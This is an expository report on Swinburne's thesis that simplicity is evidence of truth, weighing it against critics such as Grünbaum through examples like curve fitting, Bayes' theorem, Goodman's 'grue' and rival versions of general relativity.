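# Simplicity in science and in Swinburne's philosophy: is complexity a fault only when a theory does not need it?

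## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

When two theories account for the same observations, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about this preference. Some regard it as a matter of convenience or taste, and others think simplicity is a sign of truth.

Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of science and religion at Oxford, holds that simplicity is a sign of truth, and argued for this in his 1997 book *Simplicity as Evidence of Truth*. If several theories claim equally much about the world, give the observed data the same probability and agree equally well with whatever else people have reason to accept, then he thinks "the simplest is most probably true". His critic Adolf Grünbaum quotes these words in *Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?* (2007). Swinburne also holds that this principle is a priori, which means that its justification does not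 come from observation.

Grünbaum and other critics reply that a theory should be as complex as prediction and explanation require, and that complexity is a fault only when neither requires it. The report calls this view the need criterion, and calls a part of a theory idle if the theory would predict and explain just as much without it. If neither of two theories has idle parts, critics who hold this view see no reason to think the simpler one more likely to be true.

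The two positions overlap a good deal. Swinburne (2010) remarks in *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe* that astronomers do not postulate an extra planet unless it makes their data more probable, and a defender of the need criterion would agree. The positions differ when two rival theories both explain everything they are meant to explain. Swinburne still ranks such theories by simplicity, whereas the need criterion, taken strictly, ranks them equally.

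Much therefore depends on the phrase "other things being equal". *Is Simplicity an Adequate Criterion of Theory Choice?* (Göhner, Kaiser and Suhm, 2008) sets out the four criteria by which Swinburne judges theories. Two are a posteriori, which means they depend on experience: how well a theory yields the data, and how well it fits background evidence, or what people already accept about matters outside the theory. The other two, simplicity and scope, are a priori. Scope is Swinburne's word for how much a theory claims about the world, in extent and precision. A theory that claims more has more chances to be wrong. Swinburne offers no scale for weighing the four criteria against each other, so he argues mostly from cases in which theories differ in only one respect.

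The purest such case is an exact tie, in which rival theories give the available evidence the same probability and fit background evidence equally well. The biologist Kent Holsinger, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, thought that hypotheses seldom explain the same facts equally well, and that the principle would therefore have little use. Swinburne thinks exact ties are everywhere, for a reason illustrated below with a simple curve.

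### Occam's razor

Both sides can trace their views to Occam's razor, the maxim that one should not posit more than is needed. Its familiar Latin form is *entia non sunt multiplicanda praeter necessitatem* (entities are not to be multiplied beyond necessity). William of Ockham, the fourteenth-century philosopher, seems never to have written that sentence. In 1918 Thorburn pointed out that nearly every modern logic book since the mid-nineteenth century had attributed the words to Ockham, and that nobody had cited any of his works for them. King (2008), in *The Primordial Existence Question and Ockham's Razor*, reports that Thorburn credited the principle to John Ponce of Cork in 1639, its modern wording to John Clauberg of Groningen in 1654, and the name "Ockham's Razor" to Sir William Hamilton in 1853. The name is older than that. Today I Found Out's *Is Ockham's Razor Actually Valid* quotes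 the theologian and astronomer Libert Froidmont writing of "Ockham's and the Nominalists' razor" in 1649.

Ockham did write something close to this. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, gives it as "plurality should not be posited without necessity" and adds that many medieval philosophers influenced by Aristotle held the same principle.

The old maxim against multiplying entities beyond necessity depends on what "necessity" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, present-day philosophers tend to replace it with a comparative principle, on which it is rational, other things being equal, to prefer the theory that commits its holder to fewer things. The encyclopedia calls this version considerably weaker, since it could hold even if almost any other consideration outweighed simplicity. In the dispute between Swinburne and his critics, though, the comparative version also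 applies to more cases. The need criterion stays close to the old maxim, which allows whatever a theory needs. Swinburne's thesis is comparative, so it can rank two theories even when neither contains anything unnecessary.

Sober distinguishes declining to assert that something no explanation needs exists (the "razor of silence") from asserting that it does not exist (the "razor of denial"). John Stuart Mill argued that there is no point in explaining an event by A and B together when A suffices, which leaves open whether B is true. The chemist Lavoisier went further. He thought that if chemists could do without phlogiston, the substance they had thought burning bodies gave off, it was "infinitely likely" that phlogiston did not exist. Silence is easier to defend because it requires no claim about B. Denial requires some reason to think that an unneeded thing probably does not exist, and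 it is hard to give one without treating simplicity as evidence in roughly Swinburne's way.

### Parsimony and elegance, belief and work

People who call a theory simple may mean different things. A theory is parsimonious if it posits few things or few kinds of thing, and elegant if its laws and their mathematical form are simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that parsimony and elegance often conflict, and gives the discovery of Neptune as an example. Other planets were straying from their calculated orbits. Astronomers explained the deviations by positing one more planet, which nobody could then observe directly, and this left the laws of celestial mechanics as simple as before. Keeping the number of planets down would have required more complicated laws.

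Positing Neptune added an object but no new kind of object, whereas most of the philosophical literature on the razor concerns kinds. It can be hard to decide what counts as a kind. The encyclopedia's example is a new subatomic particle made of familiar constituents in a new arrangement, which may or may not be a new kind. Idle entities, which a theory does not need, are the easy case, because removing one makes both the theory and the world it describes simpler, and there is no competing reason to keep it.

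The razor can also be a rule about belief or a rule about work. Under the first, people should think the simpler theory true, or at least more probable. Under the second, scientists should adopt the simpler theory for research, whatever they believe about its truth. The two rules need different defences. It is sensible to work with a formula that is easier to calculate with and test, but no claim about the structure of the world follows from that. Swinburne's thesis is about belief, so evidence that scientists habitually work with simple theories, or find them useful, does not establish it.

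### Why data alone never pick out a curve

Hang one, two and then three equal weights on a spring, and suppose that it stretches by 2, 4 and 6 centimetres. The obvious law is that the stretch in centimetres is twice the number of weights, *n*:

stretch = 2*n*

Now consider a rival:

stretch = 2*n* + *k*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)

At one, two or three weights, one of the brackets is zero, so the added term vanishes and the two formulas give the same result whatever the value of *k*. At four weights the brackets multiply to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, so the rival predicts a stretch of 8 + 6*k*. With *k* = 1 that is 14 centimetres; with *k* = −1 it is 2. Any fourth reading would fit some value of *k*. A reading of 8 centimetres would refute every version except *k* = 0, but multiplying the added term by (*n* − 4) produces new versions that fit all four readings and make different predictions for the fifth.

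Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by data. Any finite set of observations fits endlessly many theories, which disagree about what happens next. The problem affects physical theories as well as curves. Swinburne describes a rival to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravitation, that matches it in every observation so far but has different equations take over once the galaxies reach a certain average distance apart, which they will do tomorrow. In *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse* (2012), he concludes that without simplicity "we can make no inferences beyond our evidence". This is why he is confident that exact ties are common. He could say that they seem rare to working scientists because nobody bothers to write down the silly rivals.

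The spring also shows why the need criterion is harder to apply than it seems. The added term contributes nothing to fitting the three existing readings, so by that measure the theory does not need it. But removing it changes the theory's prediction for the fourth. A critic of Swinburne can say that a theory needs only the terms required to fit the known data. The critic must then explain why dropping the term should make the prediction for the fourth weight more trustworthy, if simplicity is no guide to truth.

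One answer is that people know a lot about springs and have seen nothing to suggest a sudden lurch at the fourth weight. The philosopher Elliott Sober has long defended a view of this kind, on which appeals to parsimony are reasonable when facts about the particular subject make them so. Swinburne replies, in discussing general relativity, that the background theories have doctored rivals too. If simplicity counted for nothing, those rivals would be as probable as the accepted theories, and they would fit with the doctored theory under discussion. He therefore thinks the justification must stop at something a priori. Empiricists, who hold that knowledge of the world comes from experience, find it hard to see how anyone could know such a thing without observation.

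### Adjustable parameters

Until someone chooses a value for *k*, it is an adjustable parameter, a number that a theory leaves open and that someone sets by fitting the data. The formula *an*, for a stretch proportional to the number of weights, has one such number. The straight line *an* + *b* has two, and the parabola *an* + *b* + *cn*² has three. Adjustable parameters make fitting easy. Some curve of the form *an* + *b* + *cn*² will pass through any three readings at different values of *n*, so fitting 2, 4 and 6 centimetres is no achievement for that formula. The formula *an* also fits these readings, but it would not have fitted many other sets of three.

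Statisticians often measure complexity this way. The best-known case, which Sober describes, is Hirotugu Akaike's work in the 1970s on estimating how accurately a model will predict. But counting parameters is different from judging how complicated a formula is. If we fix *k* at 1, the rival law for the spring has no adjustable parameters, just like the law 2*n*, yet it is still the more complicated formula. So a reason to distrust theories with many adjustable parameters is not by itself a reason to distrust the rival law.

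### Where simplicity could enter the probabilities

Swinburne states his thesis in terms of probability, and the relevant piece of mathematics is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For two rival hypotheses it takes a short form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses before anyone considers the evidence. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the evidence, and the likelihood ratio divides one hypothesis's likelihood by the other's. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. If the first hypothesis starts as a 3 to 1 favourite and gives the evidence a probability of 0.8, while its rival gives it 0.2, the posterior odds are 3 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 12, or 12 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis.

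If two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their prior odds stay the same. Swinburne and his critics can both accept this, since it is only arithmetic. They disagree about whether simplicity should affect the prior odds at all.

Swinburne holds that the prior probability of a theory with no background evidence depends solely on its simplicity and scope. Many users of Bayes' theorem treat prior probabilities as personal degrees of confidence. According to a review of his 2001 book *Epistemic Justification* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Swinburne means a stricter value that depends wholly on the content of the propositions and that one can in principle work out a priori. His forerunners Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 that scientists should give simpler equations higher prior probabilities. Their proposal covered an infinite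 list of equations, whose probabilities cannot all be equal and above zero because they would add up to more than 1. They must shrink toward zero, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. This does not by itself justify favoring simplicity, because the probabilities could still add up to 1 with a complicated equation at the head of the list.

Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. If a straight line counts as a parabola whose squared term is multiplied by zero, then "the law is some straight line" cannot be more probable than "the law is some parabola". A defender of Wrinch and Jeffreys can avoid this objection by comparing straight lines only with parabolas that curve. The two hypotheses then exclude each other, and logic alone does not determine which is more probable.

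Simplicity might instead affect the likelihood, and one of Swinburne's examples shows how easily it can be assigned to either the prior probability or the likelihood. Three pages from an ancient library are found in similar handwriting, and they seem to contain one continuous philosophical argument. Either one person wrote them, or three philosophers with similar handwriting independently thought of the same argument, and a different page survived from each philosopher's text. Swinburne says that both hypotheses predict the pages equally well, and that the first is more probable because it posits one writer rather than three.

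But the likelihoods are equal only because Swinburne has written the coincidences into the second hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis were only that three people wrote the pages, and the chance of all three having such similar handwriting were 1 in 10,000. That factor would then lower the likelihood. When the similar handwriting is part of the hypothesis, the same factor lowers the prior instead, and the final odds do not change. Swinburne stipulates that there is no relevant background evidence, but readers are bound to use what they know about handwriting. They may favor a single author more because of that knowledge than because of any general preference for fewer authors.

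The remaining possibility is that simplicity has no place in the formula. McAllister (1991), in *The Simplicity of Theories*, quotes the philosopher W. H. Newton-Smith, who saw "no reason" to take greater simplicity as a sign of being nearer the truth. One argument for this position is that judging which of two theories is simpler requires first making a choice that looks arbitrary. McAllister illustrates this with Rom Harré's several ways of ranking formulas, such as preferring whole-number powers, the lowest power, or the fewest independent variables. These preferences can conflict, since *x*² has a whole-number power but *x* to the power 1.5 has a lower one.

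If simplicity depends on who is judging, it can hardly be a guide to something objective such as truth. This argument works reasonably well for close calls like that one, but it is less convincing for the spring, where the straight line has a lower power than its rival and does no worse on either of Harré's other tests.

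## What Swinburne means by simplicity

Swinburne accepts that his thesis needs an objective notion of simplicity. Without one, he writes in his 2012 paper, it would not be an objective matter whether evidence makes a hypothesis probable. He therefore explains what he means by simplicity and how it relates to the other things that make an explanation good.

### The four criteria

Swinburne's four criteria are yielding the data, fit with background evidence, simplicity and small scope. For a hypothesis to yield the data, the evidence should be probable if the hypothesis is true and improbable if it is false. Simplicity and scope are a priori because they depend on the hypothesis itself, not on the evidence.

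A hypothesis's strength on one criterion can offset its weakness on another, but Swinburne gives simplicity more weight than scope. He does so because scientists regard some theories about the whole universe as probable, provided their laws are relatively simple. If large scope counted heavily against a theory, no theory of this kind would be probable.

Swinburne also uses simplicity to judge fit with background evidence. He thinks a hypothesis fits what people already accept if the two together make a simpler overall picture than a rival would. Göhner and colleagues illustrate this with chemistry. Taken alone, a theory with five chemical elements is simpler than one with 118. But if other accepted theories give reason to expect many elements, the theory with 118 makes for a simpler whole. Göhner and colleagues agree that fit and overall simplicity pick out the same theories. They deny that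 fit is nothing more than simplicity, because scientists also use background theories to design experiments and to decide which data matter, and the facets of simplicity don't help with either task.

The more a theory covers, the less background evidence there is for it to fit. Swinburne (2005), in *Prior Probabilities in the Argument From Fine Tuning*, considers a distant star whose light and position shift every month, perhaps because a giant planet is circling it. An astronomer testing that explanation can draw on what is already known about gravity, light and other planetary systems. Newton was looking for a theory of all mechanical phenomena, so he had few neighbouring fields to consult, and someone looking for a theory of everything would have none.

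### The facets

Swinburne lists several respects, or facets, in which one theory can be simpler than another, rather than defining simplicity in one line. His 1997 book has six, and his 2005 paper gives a similar list: few things, few kinds of thing, few properties and kinds of property, properties that are easy to observe, few laws relating few variables, and simple mathematics. Tapp (2018), in *Utrum verum et simplex convertantur*, describes the result as a two-sided Occam's razor. One side concerns what a theory posits, and the other concerns how complicated its statements are. The two sides correspond to parsimony and elegance.

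Counting things requires deciding what counts as one thing. Swinburne looks for causal unity, meaning that the parts stick together, and he admits that this is a matter of degree. Astronomers can treat a double star as one object for some purposes but must treat it as two for others. Merely grouping things together does not make a theory simpler. Tapp points out that explaining something by the pair (*a*, *b*) instead of by *a* and *b* separately saves an entity only superficially.

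The preference for small numbers applies to how many things there are, not to how much of a property a thing has. Swinburne thinks it simpler to suppose that light travels infinitely fast than that it travels at 300,000 kilometres per second, and he says scientists preferred the infinite speed until they found strong evidence against it. He suggests the difference arises because two planets are separate things, whereas a speed of 4 feet per second does not consist of two separate speeds of 2 feet per second.

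A theory is also simpler if it involves few kinds of things. Fundamental particles, such as electrons and quarks, meet this standard well because there are very few kinds, distinguished by a handful of properties such as mass, charge and spin. Physicists should not attribute another property to a particle unless doing so explains more. Swinburne counts "green", "mass" and "bright" as one property each, because people grasp them by comparison with clear examples. If a definition joins several such properties with "and" or "or", he counts the result as two or more properties.

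The remaining facets concern laws. A theory is simpler if it has fewer separate laws, and a law is simpler if it relates fewer quantities. For example, a law for the pressure of a gas is simpler if pressure depends on three other quantities (the volume of the container, the temperature and a constant for the kind of gas) than if it depends on four. A law is also simpler if the mathematics relating its quantities is simpler.

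### From laws to powers

Göhner and colleagues quote Swinburne as saying that his 1997 book is mainly limited to theories "consisting of one or more purported laws of nature". His 2010 paper uses a different account of laws, in which the world contains things with powers and liabilities. A power is an ability to bring something about, and a liability is a tendency to use that power in certain circumstances. A piece of iron expands because it has the power to expand and the liability to do so when heated. "All iron expands when heated" describes what pieces of iron are like, but strictly speaking it is not part of the explanation.

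Laws are therefore no longer a separate item on the list. Powers and liabilities are properties, so the preference for few properties has to replace the earlier preference for few laws. Swinburne's example is someone who walks one mile at 3 miles per hour on one day and two miles at the same speed on another. We could credit the walker with two powers, each lasting one day. It is simpler to suppose a single lasting power to walk at least two miles a day at that speed, which explains both walks and leads us to expect that the person could do it again.

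The 2010 version has the advantage of covering explanations by people's purposes and beliefs as well as explanations in physics. But it also changes what we count. If laws are items in their own right, one law can cover a trillion electrons that behave alike. The 2010 version instead assigns the behavior to each electron separately, so there are a trillion things with matching powers, and the match itself seems to need explaining. This matters more for Swinburne's arguments about God, discussed later in this report, than for his examples from science.

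### What has to be understood first

In mathematics, Swinburne counts A as simpler than B if people can understand A without B but cannot understand B without A. Addition is simpler than multiplication by this rule. A child can add without knowing how to multiply, but nobody can grasp multiplication without addition, because 4 × 3 means 4 + 4 + 4. Powers are repeated multiplication, so they are more complex than multiplication.

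The rule also applies to numbers. Swinburne says that we can understand 5 only as 4 + 1, but can understand 4 without any notion of 5. Small whole numbers are therefore simpler than large ones. Whole numbers are simpler than fractions, fractions than real numbers (which include the square root of 2), and real numbers than complex numbers (which include the square root of −1).

Swinburne compares two laws for a gas. One is the Boyle-Charles law:

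*pv* = *KT*

Here *p* is the pressure, *v* the volume, *T* the temperature and *K* a constant that varies with the kind of gas. The law uses only multiplication. Its rival, which Swinburne made up, contains a logarithm, a square root and the square of the temperature. We need to understand multiplication to understand any of these, but not vice versa. Swinburne thinks that if both kinds of law yielded the data and fitted the background evidence equally well, the first kind would be more likely to be true.

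This rule can settle some of the disputes that make simplicity look arbitrary. Harré's preferences conflicted over whether *x*² or *x* to the power 1.5 is simpler. Raising *x* to the power 1.5 means taking the square root of *x*³, so one has to understand whole-number powers first, which makes *x*² simpler under the rule. But the rule does not rank, for example, a law containing sines against a law containing logarithms, because people can learn about either without the other. It also does not measure how much simpler one law is than another, which we would need to know before weighing mathematical simplicity against the other facets.

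There is also a question about what the rule means by "understand". Mathematicians can sometimes reverse the usual order of definition. For positive whole numbers, *a* + *b* = *c* is true exactly when:

(1 + *ac*)(1 + *bc*) = 1 + *c*²(1 + *ab*)

With *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 5, both sides equal 176. The only addition in this equation is the addition of 1, which just means moving to the next number. So someone who had multiplication and the idea of a next number could use them to define addition. Swinburne can fairly reply that nobody learns to add this way, and that his rule is about understanding, not about which formal definitions are possible. But then the ranking depends partly on how people come to understand mathematics. Tapp quotes him as saying that our understanding of simplicity is "very much the product of our scientific and mathematical upbringing".

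Swinburne has described the precision of his rule in different ways. In *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God* (2011) he called mathematical simplicity "precisely defined". A year later he said that it could be defined objectively "to a considerable extent", a claim that is easier to defend.

### Accessible properties and "grue"

Swinburne prefers theories whose properties are accessible, meaning open to observation or to experience more generally. He uses this preference to answer a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose that "grue" means "green before 2050, or blue thereafter". Every emerald examined so far is green and, since it is not yet 2050, also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the observations equally well, but they lead us to expect different colors in 2051. Swinburne says that the green hypothesis is simpler, and so more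 probable, because the definition of "grue" combines an accessible property, green, with a date.

But the definitions also work in the other direction. Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, adds Goodman's companion word "bleen", for things that are blue before 2050 and green afterwards. "Green" can then be defined as grue until 2050 and bleen from then on, so a speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" would describe emeralds that stay green as changing. The two vocabularies give opposite answers about which hypothesis is simpler, whether we count changes or measure the shortest sentence that states each hypothesis. Swinburne's rule about definitions is not enough to decide between the vocabularies, because each pair of words can be defined using the other.

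Accessibility is supposed to break the symmetry between green and grue. People can see that an emerald is green without knowing the date, but they need the date to tell whether it is grue. In a footnote, Swinburne discusses a creature that could simply see grueness without knowing the date. He says that it would be picking out a different property, grue*, by its similarity to examples. Grue* things and grue things would have coincided so far, but nothing guarantees that they always will. Since we have no access to grue*, we cannot use it in our explanations.

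That explains why humans reason with "green", but it does less to show that the green hypothesis is more probable. The creature could use Swinburne's rule too. It would conclude that all emeralds are grue*, and if grue* things continued to coincide with grue things, it would expect blue emeralds in 2051. Both observers would have examined the same stones and followed the same rule, so Swinburne would have to say either that one kind of perception is better suited to finding the truth or that the probability of a hypothesis depends on who is considering it. Neither answer fits easily with the idea that simplicity is a feature of the hypothesis itself.

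Langtry (2011), in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism*, makes a more general version of this objection. What people can readily observe depends on their senses and on equipment such as telescopes, and both could have been different. But a hypothesis's simplicity must not vary in this way if it is to determine an a priori probability. Langtry reports Swinburne's answer that whether we can observe some properties depends logically on whether we can observe others. This is plausible for "grue" as Goodman defined it, because checking for grueness involves checking a color. Langtry doubts that the answer works generally. He thinks Swinburne would have to treat some laws of nature, such as those about the wavelengths of radiation, as necessary truths to make the answer independent of any particular species' senses.

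### When the facets disagree

Sometimes scientists can reduce the number of laws only by making each law more complicated. Swinburne acknowledges that the facets of simplicity often have to be weighed against each other and that it is not always clear which theory is simplest overall, though he says that in many paradigm cases it is. He has no formula for the weighing and appeals to the ordinary judgements of scientists, historians and detectives. In his 2005 paper he says he arrived at his list of facets from such judgements, by considering cases in which people think one hypothesis more probable than another of equal scope that explains the evidence equally well. He allows that his account "may not be perfectly correct".

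This kind of agreement is enough for the law of the spring, but some well-known theories are harder to rank. Maxwell (2000), in *Simplicity*, says that Newton's theory of gravity is simpler than Einstein's in one obvious sense and Einstein's is simpler in another. Physicists have not had to settle which sense matters more, since observation favors Einstein. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists weigh the virtues of theories differently, and that this is a matter of taste. Sober finds little argument in Kuhn for this view. He thinks we must examine particular proposals before we can tell whether there is a best way to weigh simplicity against other virtues. Swinburne could agree, but he does not offer a proposal detailed enough to examine.

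Swinburne's distinction between simplicity and scope resolves one apparent conflict. Sober notes that people describe simpler theories both as making fewer assumptions and as having fewer adjustable parameters. A straight line has fewer parameters than the parabola *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², but it makes an extra assumption, that *c* is exactly zero. In Swinburne's terms, this assumption adds to the line's scope and does not make it less simple. He can say that the line is simpler even though it claims more, and that simplicity matters more than scope.

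A harder example from Sober concerns human motives. Psychological egoists think that people ultimately want only their own benefit, while pluralists think that people also have ultimate desires for the good of others. Egoism is simpler if we count types of ultimate desire, because it has one instead of two. But to explain why people help each other, egoists have to suppose that people believe helping will benefit themselves. Pluralists do not need to suppose this, so pluralism is simpler if we count these beliefs. King observes that Sober gives no criterion for deciding which to count.

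Swinburne's list includes both desires and beliefs, so he would presumably count them all. That does not help much, because egoism has one type of desire and at least one additional belief, while pluralism has two types of desire. He could say that the additional belief follows from a general tendency to learn from experience, which both theories need anyway, but he would then need evidence that experience teaches people that they benefit from helping others. The more natural reply is that egoism against pluralism is one of the unclear cases. The example should still make us cautious about relying on practice. Sober suggests that social scientists may often have favored egoism because it looked simpler. If so, they relied on a count that changes once beliefs are included.

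Langtry raises a similar problem about properties. Being a bachelor might combine two properties (being unmarried and being a man) or four (being unmarried, adult, male and human). We also need to know which properties a hypothesis postulates before we can count them. If a hypothesis postulated every property mentioned in anything that follows from it, then "snow is white" would absurdly postulate the property of being a proton, because it logically implies "either snow is white or there are protons".

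Swinburne rejects that principle, as he told Langtry in correspondence. Without it, Langtry sees no grounds for saying that "this tablet contains aspirin" postulates the property of containing an acid, although aspirin is an acid. The simplicity of the hypothesis would then depend on the words used to state it. Counting only the properties that something must have if the hypothesis is true would avoid the protons. But Langtry replies that this gives no way to assess hypotheses such as "if there are black holes then they all emit Hawking radiation", which can be true even if nothing has the properties they mention. This objection seems less serious for the theories that Swinburne mostly discusses, which postulate things with certain properties, but it is a problem for a definition meant to cover hypotheses in general.

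*Simplicity and natural theology* proposes that whatever is right in Swinburne's criterion follows from a more basic criterion of coherence. A single standard might give some guidance when the facets of simplicity conflict, but it would also mean that simplicity is not fundamental in the way Swinburne thinks.

### Rewriting every law as *A* = 0

Maxwell describes a trick, which he credits to the physicist Richard Feynman, for making any set of laws look simple. Start with two laws, *F* = *ma* (force equals mass times acceleration) and Newton's law of gravity, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*d*². For each law, subtract one side from the other and square the result:

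*A*₁ = (*F* − *ma*)²

*A*₂ = (*F* − *Gm*₁*m*₂/*d*²)²

Each of these quantities is zero exactly when the corresponding law holds. Squares of real numbers are never negative, so the sum of the two quantities, *A*, is zero only if both are zero. The equation *A* = 0 therefore states both laws. The same procedure works for a universe with a million million unrelated laws, whose complete physics could also be written as *A* = 0.

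In his 2005 paper, Swinburne says that we should judge a theory by its simplest formulation. He was thinking of someone adding terms to a plain equation such as *x* = *y* to make it look complicated without changing what it means. His rule ensures that we still count such a theory as simple. It does not help us identify complicated theories that have been made to look simple, and it might even seem to favor *A* = 0, which is about as short as an equation can be.

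Swinburne has a better reply, based on his rule about understanding. Nobody can understand *A* without first understanding *A*₁, *A*₂ and all the rest, so *A* = 0 is not a simpler way to state the laws. He could add that *A* does not count as one property, since its definition combines a vast number of them. This answers Feynman's trick as it stands, but a critic could imagine an instrument that measured *A* directly, much as the imaginary creature sees grueness. Swinburne would then have to rely on accessibility again, with the problems already described.

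Langtry also finds a difficulty in the phrase "simplest formulation". Logically equivalent formulations must have the same probability. If simplicity helps to determine probability, it is hard to see how one of these formulations could be simpler than another in the relevant sense, unless a difference in scope exactly cancelled the effect. To repair this, Langtry suggests assessing each formulation on the facets and assigning the best result to all of them. This seems workable in principle, although we could seldom be certain that we had found the best formulation.

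Maxwell's solution is to judge simplicity by the content of theories instead of their form. A universe with a million million different laws is disunified, however compactly someone writes them down. In a more unified theory, the same laws hold in all regions of space and time and for all masses and speeds, and there are fewer kinds of physical entity. By this standard, the version of general relativity whose equations change tomorrow is less unified than the original in any notation. But Maxwell measures simplicity by how well the whole of fundamental physics exemplifies the idea that the universe has a unified structure, and he expects more specific ideas of simplicity to change as physics develops. Swinburne cannot adopt this measure as it stands, because he wants people to be able to judge simplicity before they accept any view about what the universe is like.

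## Swinburne's argument that simplicity is evidence of truth

Swinburne's facets tell us which of two theories is simpler, at least in clear cases. They do not tell us why the simpler theory should be more likely to be true. His answer is that otherwise nobody would have any reason to expect one thing rather than another tomorrow. King quotes the central passage of the 1997 book, which says that data can make one theory more probable than another only if there are "a priori criteria for extrapolating from the data in one direction" and not in others. Together with Swinburne's later papers, this passage gives the following argument:

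1. For any finite set of data, there are infinitely many incompatible theories that have equal scope and give the data the same probability.
2. People are right to think some of these theories, and their predictions, more probable than others.
3. Data, background evidence, scope and logic cannot account for the difference.
4. Simplicity can account for it.
5. Any further justification for preferring simplicity would have to come from a more basic a priori rule.

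Swinburne concludes that simplicity is evidence of truth, and he calls this principle "a fundamental synthetic a priori truth" (quoted in Tapp). "Synthetic" means that the principle, unlike "all triangles have three sides", is not true merely because of what its words mean.

### Ties in ordinary research

In *Bayes's Theorem*, Swinburne (2002) finds that even in everyday statistics, endlessly many theories fit the data equally well. In his example, researchers compare a large group of smokers with a large group of non-smokers, after making sure that poor diet and heart disease are equally common in both. The smokers develop cancer more often. But they also have other things in common. For example, they all live in houses whose numbers appear on a list of the smokers' house numbers. "Living in a house on this list causes cancer" fits the results as well as "smoking causes cancer" does.

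A second study with new participants would probably refute the house-number hypothesis, but a longer list that included the new smokers' houses would fit both studies. If we allow rivals as silly as this one, it is hard to deny that ties exist. Grünbaum objects to the claim that such rivals can have equal scope.

### Can incompatible theories have equal scope?

*The Perils of Parsimony* sets out the general principle that if one theory is more parsimonious than another, and strictly equal to it in certain respects, then it is more probable given the evidence and background information. Anyone who holds such a principle has to specify those respects. Swinburne includes scope, and Grünbaum argues that incompatible theories can never be equal in scope.

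King explains that Grünbaum understands scope through the logician Alfred Tarski's definition of a theory's content as everything that follows from it deductively. Incompatible theories cannot have the same content. General relativity implies that its equations will still hold the day after tomorrow, and Swinburne's rival theory, whose equations change tomorrow, implies that they will not. Neither theory has more content than the other, because each implies something that the other rules out. If "equal scope" means "equal content", competing theories never have equal scope, so simplicity can never break a tie between them.

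Grünbaum had some grounds for reading Swinburne this way, since the 1997 book uses the notion of content. But in his 2005 paper Swinburne means something rougher by scope: how many objects a theory covers and how precise its values are. Two hypotheses can be equal in both respects and still contradict each other. "This planet moves in a circle" and "this planet moves in an ellipse with an eccentricity of exactly 0.3" both specify the shape of one orbit exactly. (Eccentricity measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle.)

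Swinburne uses a similar comparison to answer Popper, who identified a theory's simplicity with how easily observations could falsify it. The claim that a planet moves in a circle has greater scope than the claim that it moves in some ellipse. But a circle and an ellipse of one particular shape have equal scope, and he thinks the circle may well be simpler.

This answers Grünbaum's objection as a point of logic, but precision is harder to measure than it looks. Suppose the specific volume of a liquid (the space a unit of its mass takes up) lies between 1 and 3. "Between 1 and 2" and "between 2 and 3" seem equally precise. But density is 1 divided by specific volume, so the first claim puts the density between 1/2 and 1, a range three times as wide as the second claim's, which is between 1/3 and 1/2. Swinburne discusses this puzzle, which Keynes credited to von Kries, as a problem for anyone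 who gives equal probabilities to equal ranges. It is also a problem for Swinburne's notion of scope, because whether two claims are equally precise can depend on which quantity we use to state them.

The puzzle does not affect general relativity and its changing rival. Both give exact values for the same quantities of the same objects at all times, so their scope is equal on any reasonable measure. Grünbaum's objection shows that "equal scope" is a vaguer condition than it first seems, but it does not rule out the ties in scope that Swinburne needs.

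### What the two examples support

Swinburne says that the two hypotheses about the manuscript pages also have equal scope, because both identify who wrote the pages. This is less convincing. The three-writer hypothesis includes the claim that three people wrote out the same argument, and it specifies which page of each text survived. The one-writer hypothesis includes no claim about lost pages. By Swinburne's own account, the three-writer hypothesis therefore has greater scope, so we could prefer a single writer for that reason without appealing to simplicity.

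To make the comparison fairer, suppose that each text had three pages and that the single writer made three copies, of which only the first page of one, the second page of another and the third page of the last survive. Both hypotheses now describe three texts and six lost pages. One writer still seems more probable than three, but mostly because it would be a coincidence for three writers to think and write alike. As noted earlier, readers judge that coincidence partly by what they know about handwriting, so the example is weak evidence for an a priori rule.

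General relativity and its changing rival are a better test, because they fit past observations equally well and have equal scope. Adopting a weaker theory does not help us choose between them. "The equations of general relativity have held until today" is a weaker claim than either theory and at least as probable, but it makes no prediction about tomorrow.

More data of the familiar kind cannot decide between general relativity and the changing rival either, because the two agree about everything that has happened so far. King reports Grünbaum's argument that general relativity owes its unified treatment of gravity and geometry to observation, not to a priori simplicity. Physicists had found that the mass that determines how strongly gravity pulls on a body equals the mass that determines how hard the body is to accelerate. This is a fair point about why Einstein's theory replaced Newton's,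 but the rival agrees with general relativity about this equality too, so the finding gives no reason to believe one over the other.

Something other than the data and scope must therefore favor general relativity. Swinburne says it is simplicity, because the rival needs two sets of complicated equations and general relativity needs only one. But we could equally well say that we favor general relativity because we expect the laws of nature to stay the same. This preference for uniformity overlaps with the preference for simplicity but covers much less. It gives us no reason to favor one writer over three, small whole numbers over large ones, or few kinds of particle over many. Swinburne needs other examples to support those parts of his list, and the manuscript example suggests that it is hard to find ones in which everything else is equal.

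King discusses a related suggestion, once made by Elliott Sober, that the razor is just induction applied to claims about what exists. If one cause already explains several phenomena, we extend it to a new phenomenon instead of positing another cause. On this view, arguments from simplicity are as strong as inductive arguments in general. This would be good enough for most scientists, but it would make simplicity depend on induction. Swinburne thinks induction depends on simplicity, because we need simplicity to decide which of the endless patterns in the past to extend.

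### Do our judgements show what is true?

Swinburne's argument depends heavily on the premise that people are *right* to prefer some of the tied theories. He draws his criteria from the judgements of experts and adds many imaginary cases. This is a sensible way to find out which standards people use, but it cannot show that those standards lead to the truth, because it starts from judgements that people already consider correct.

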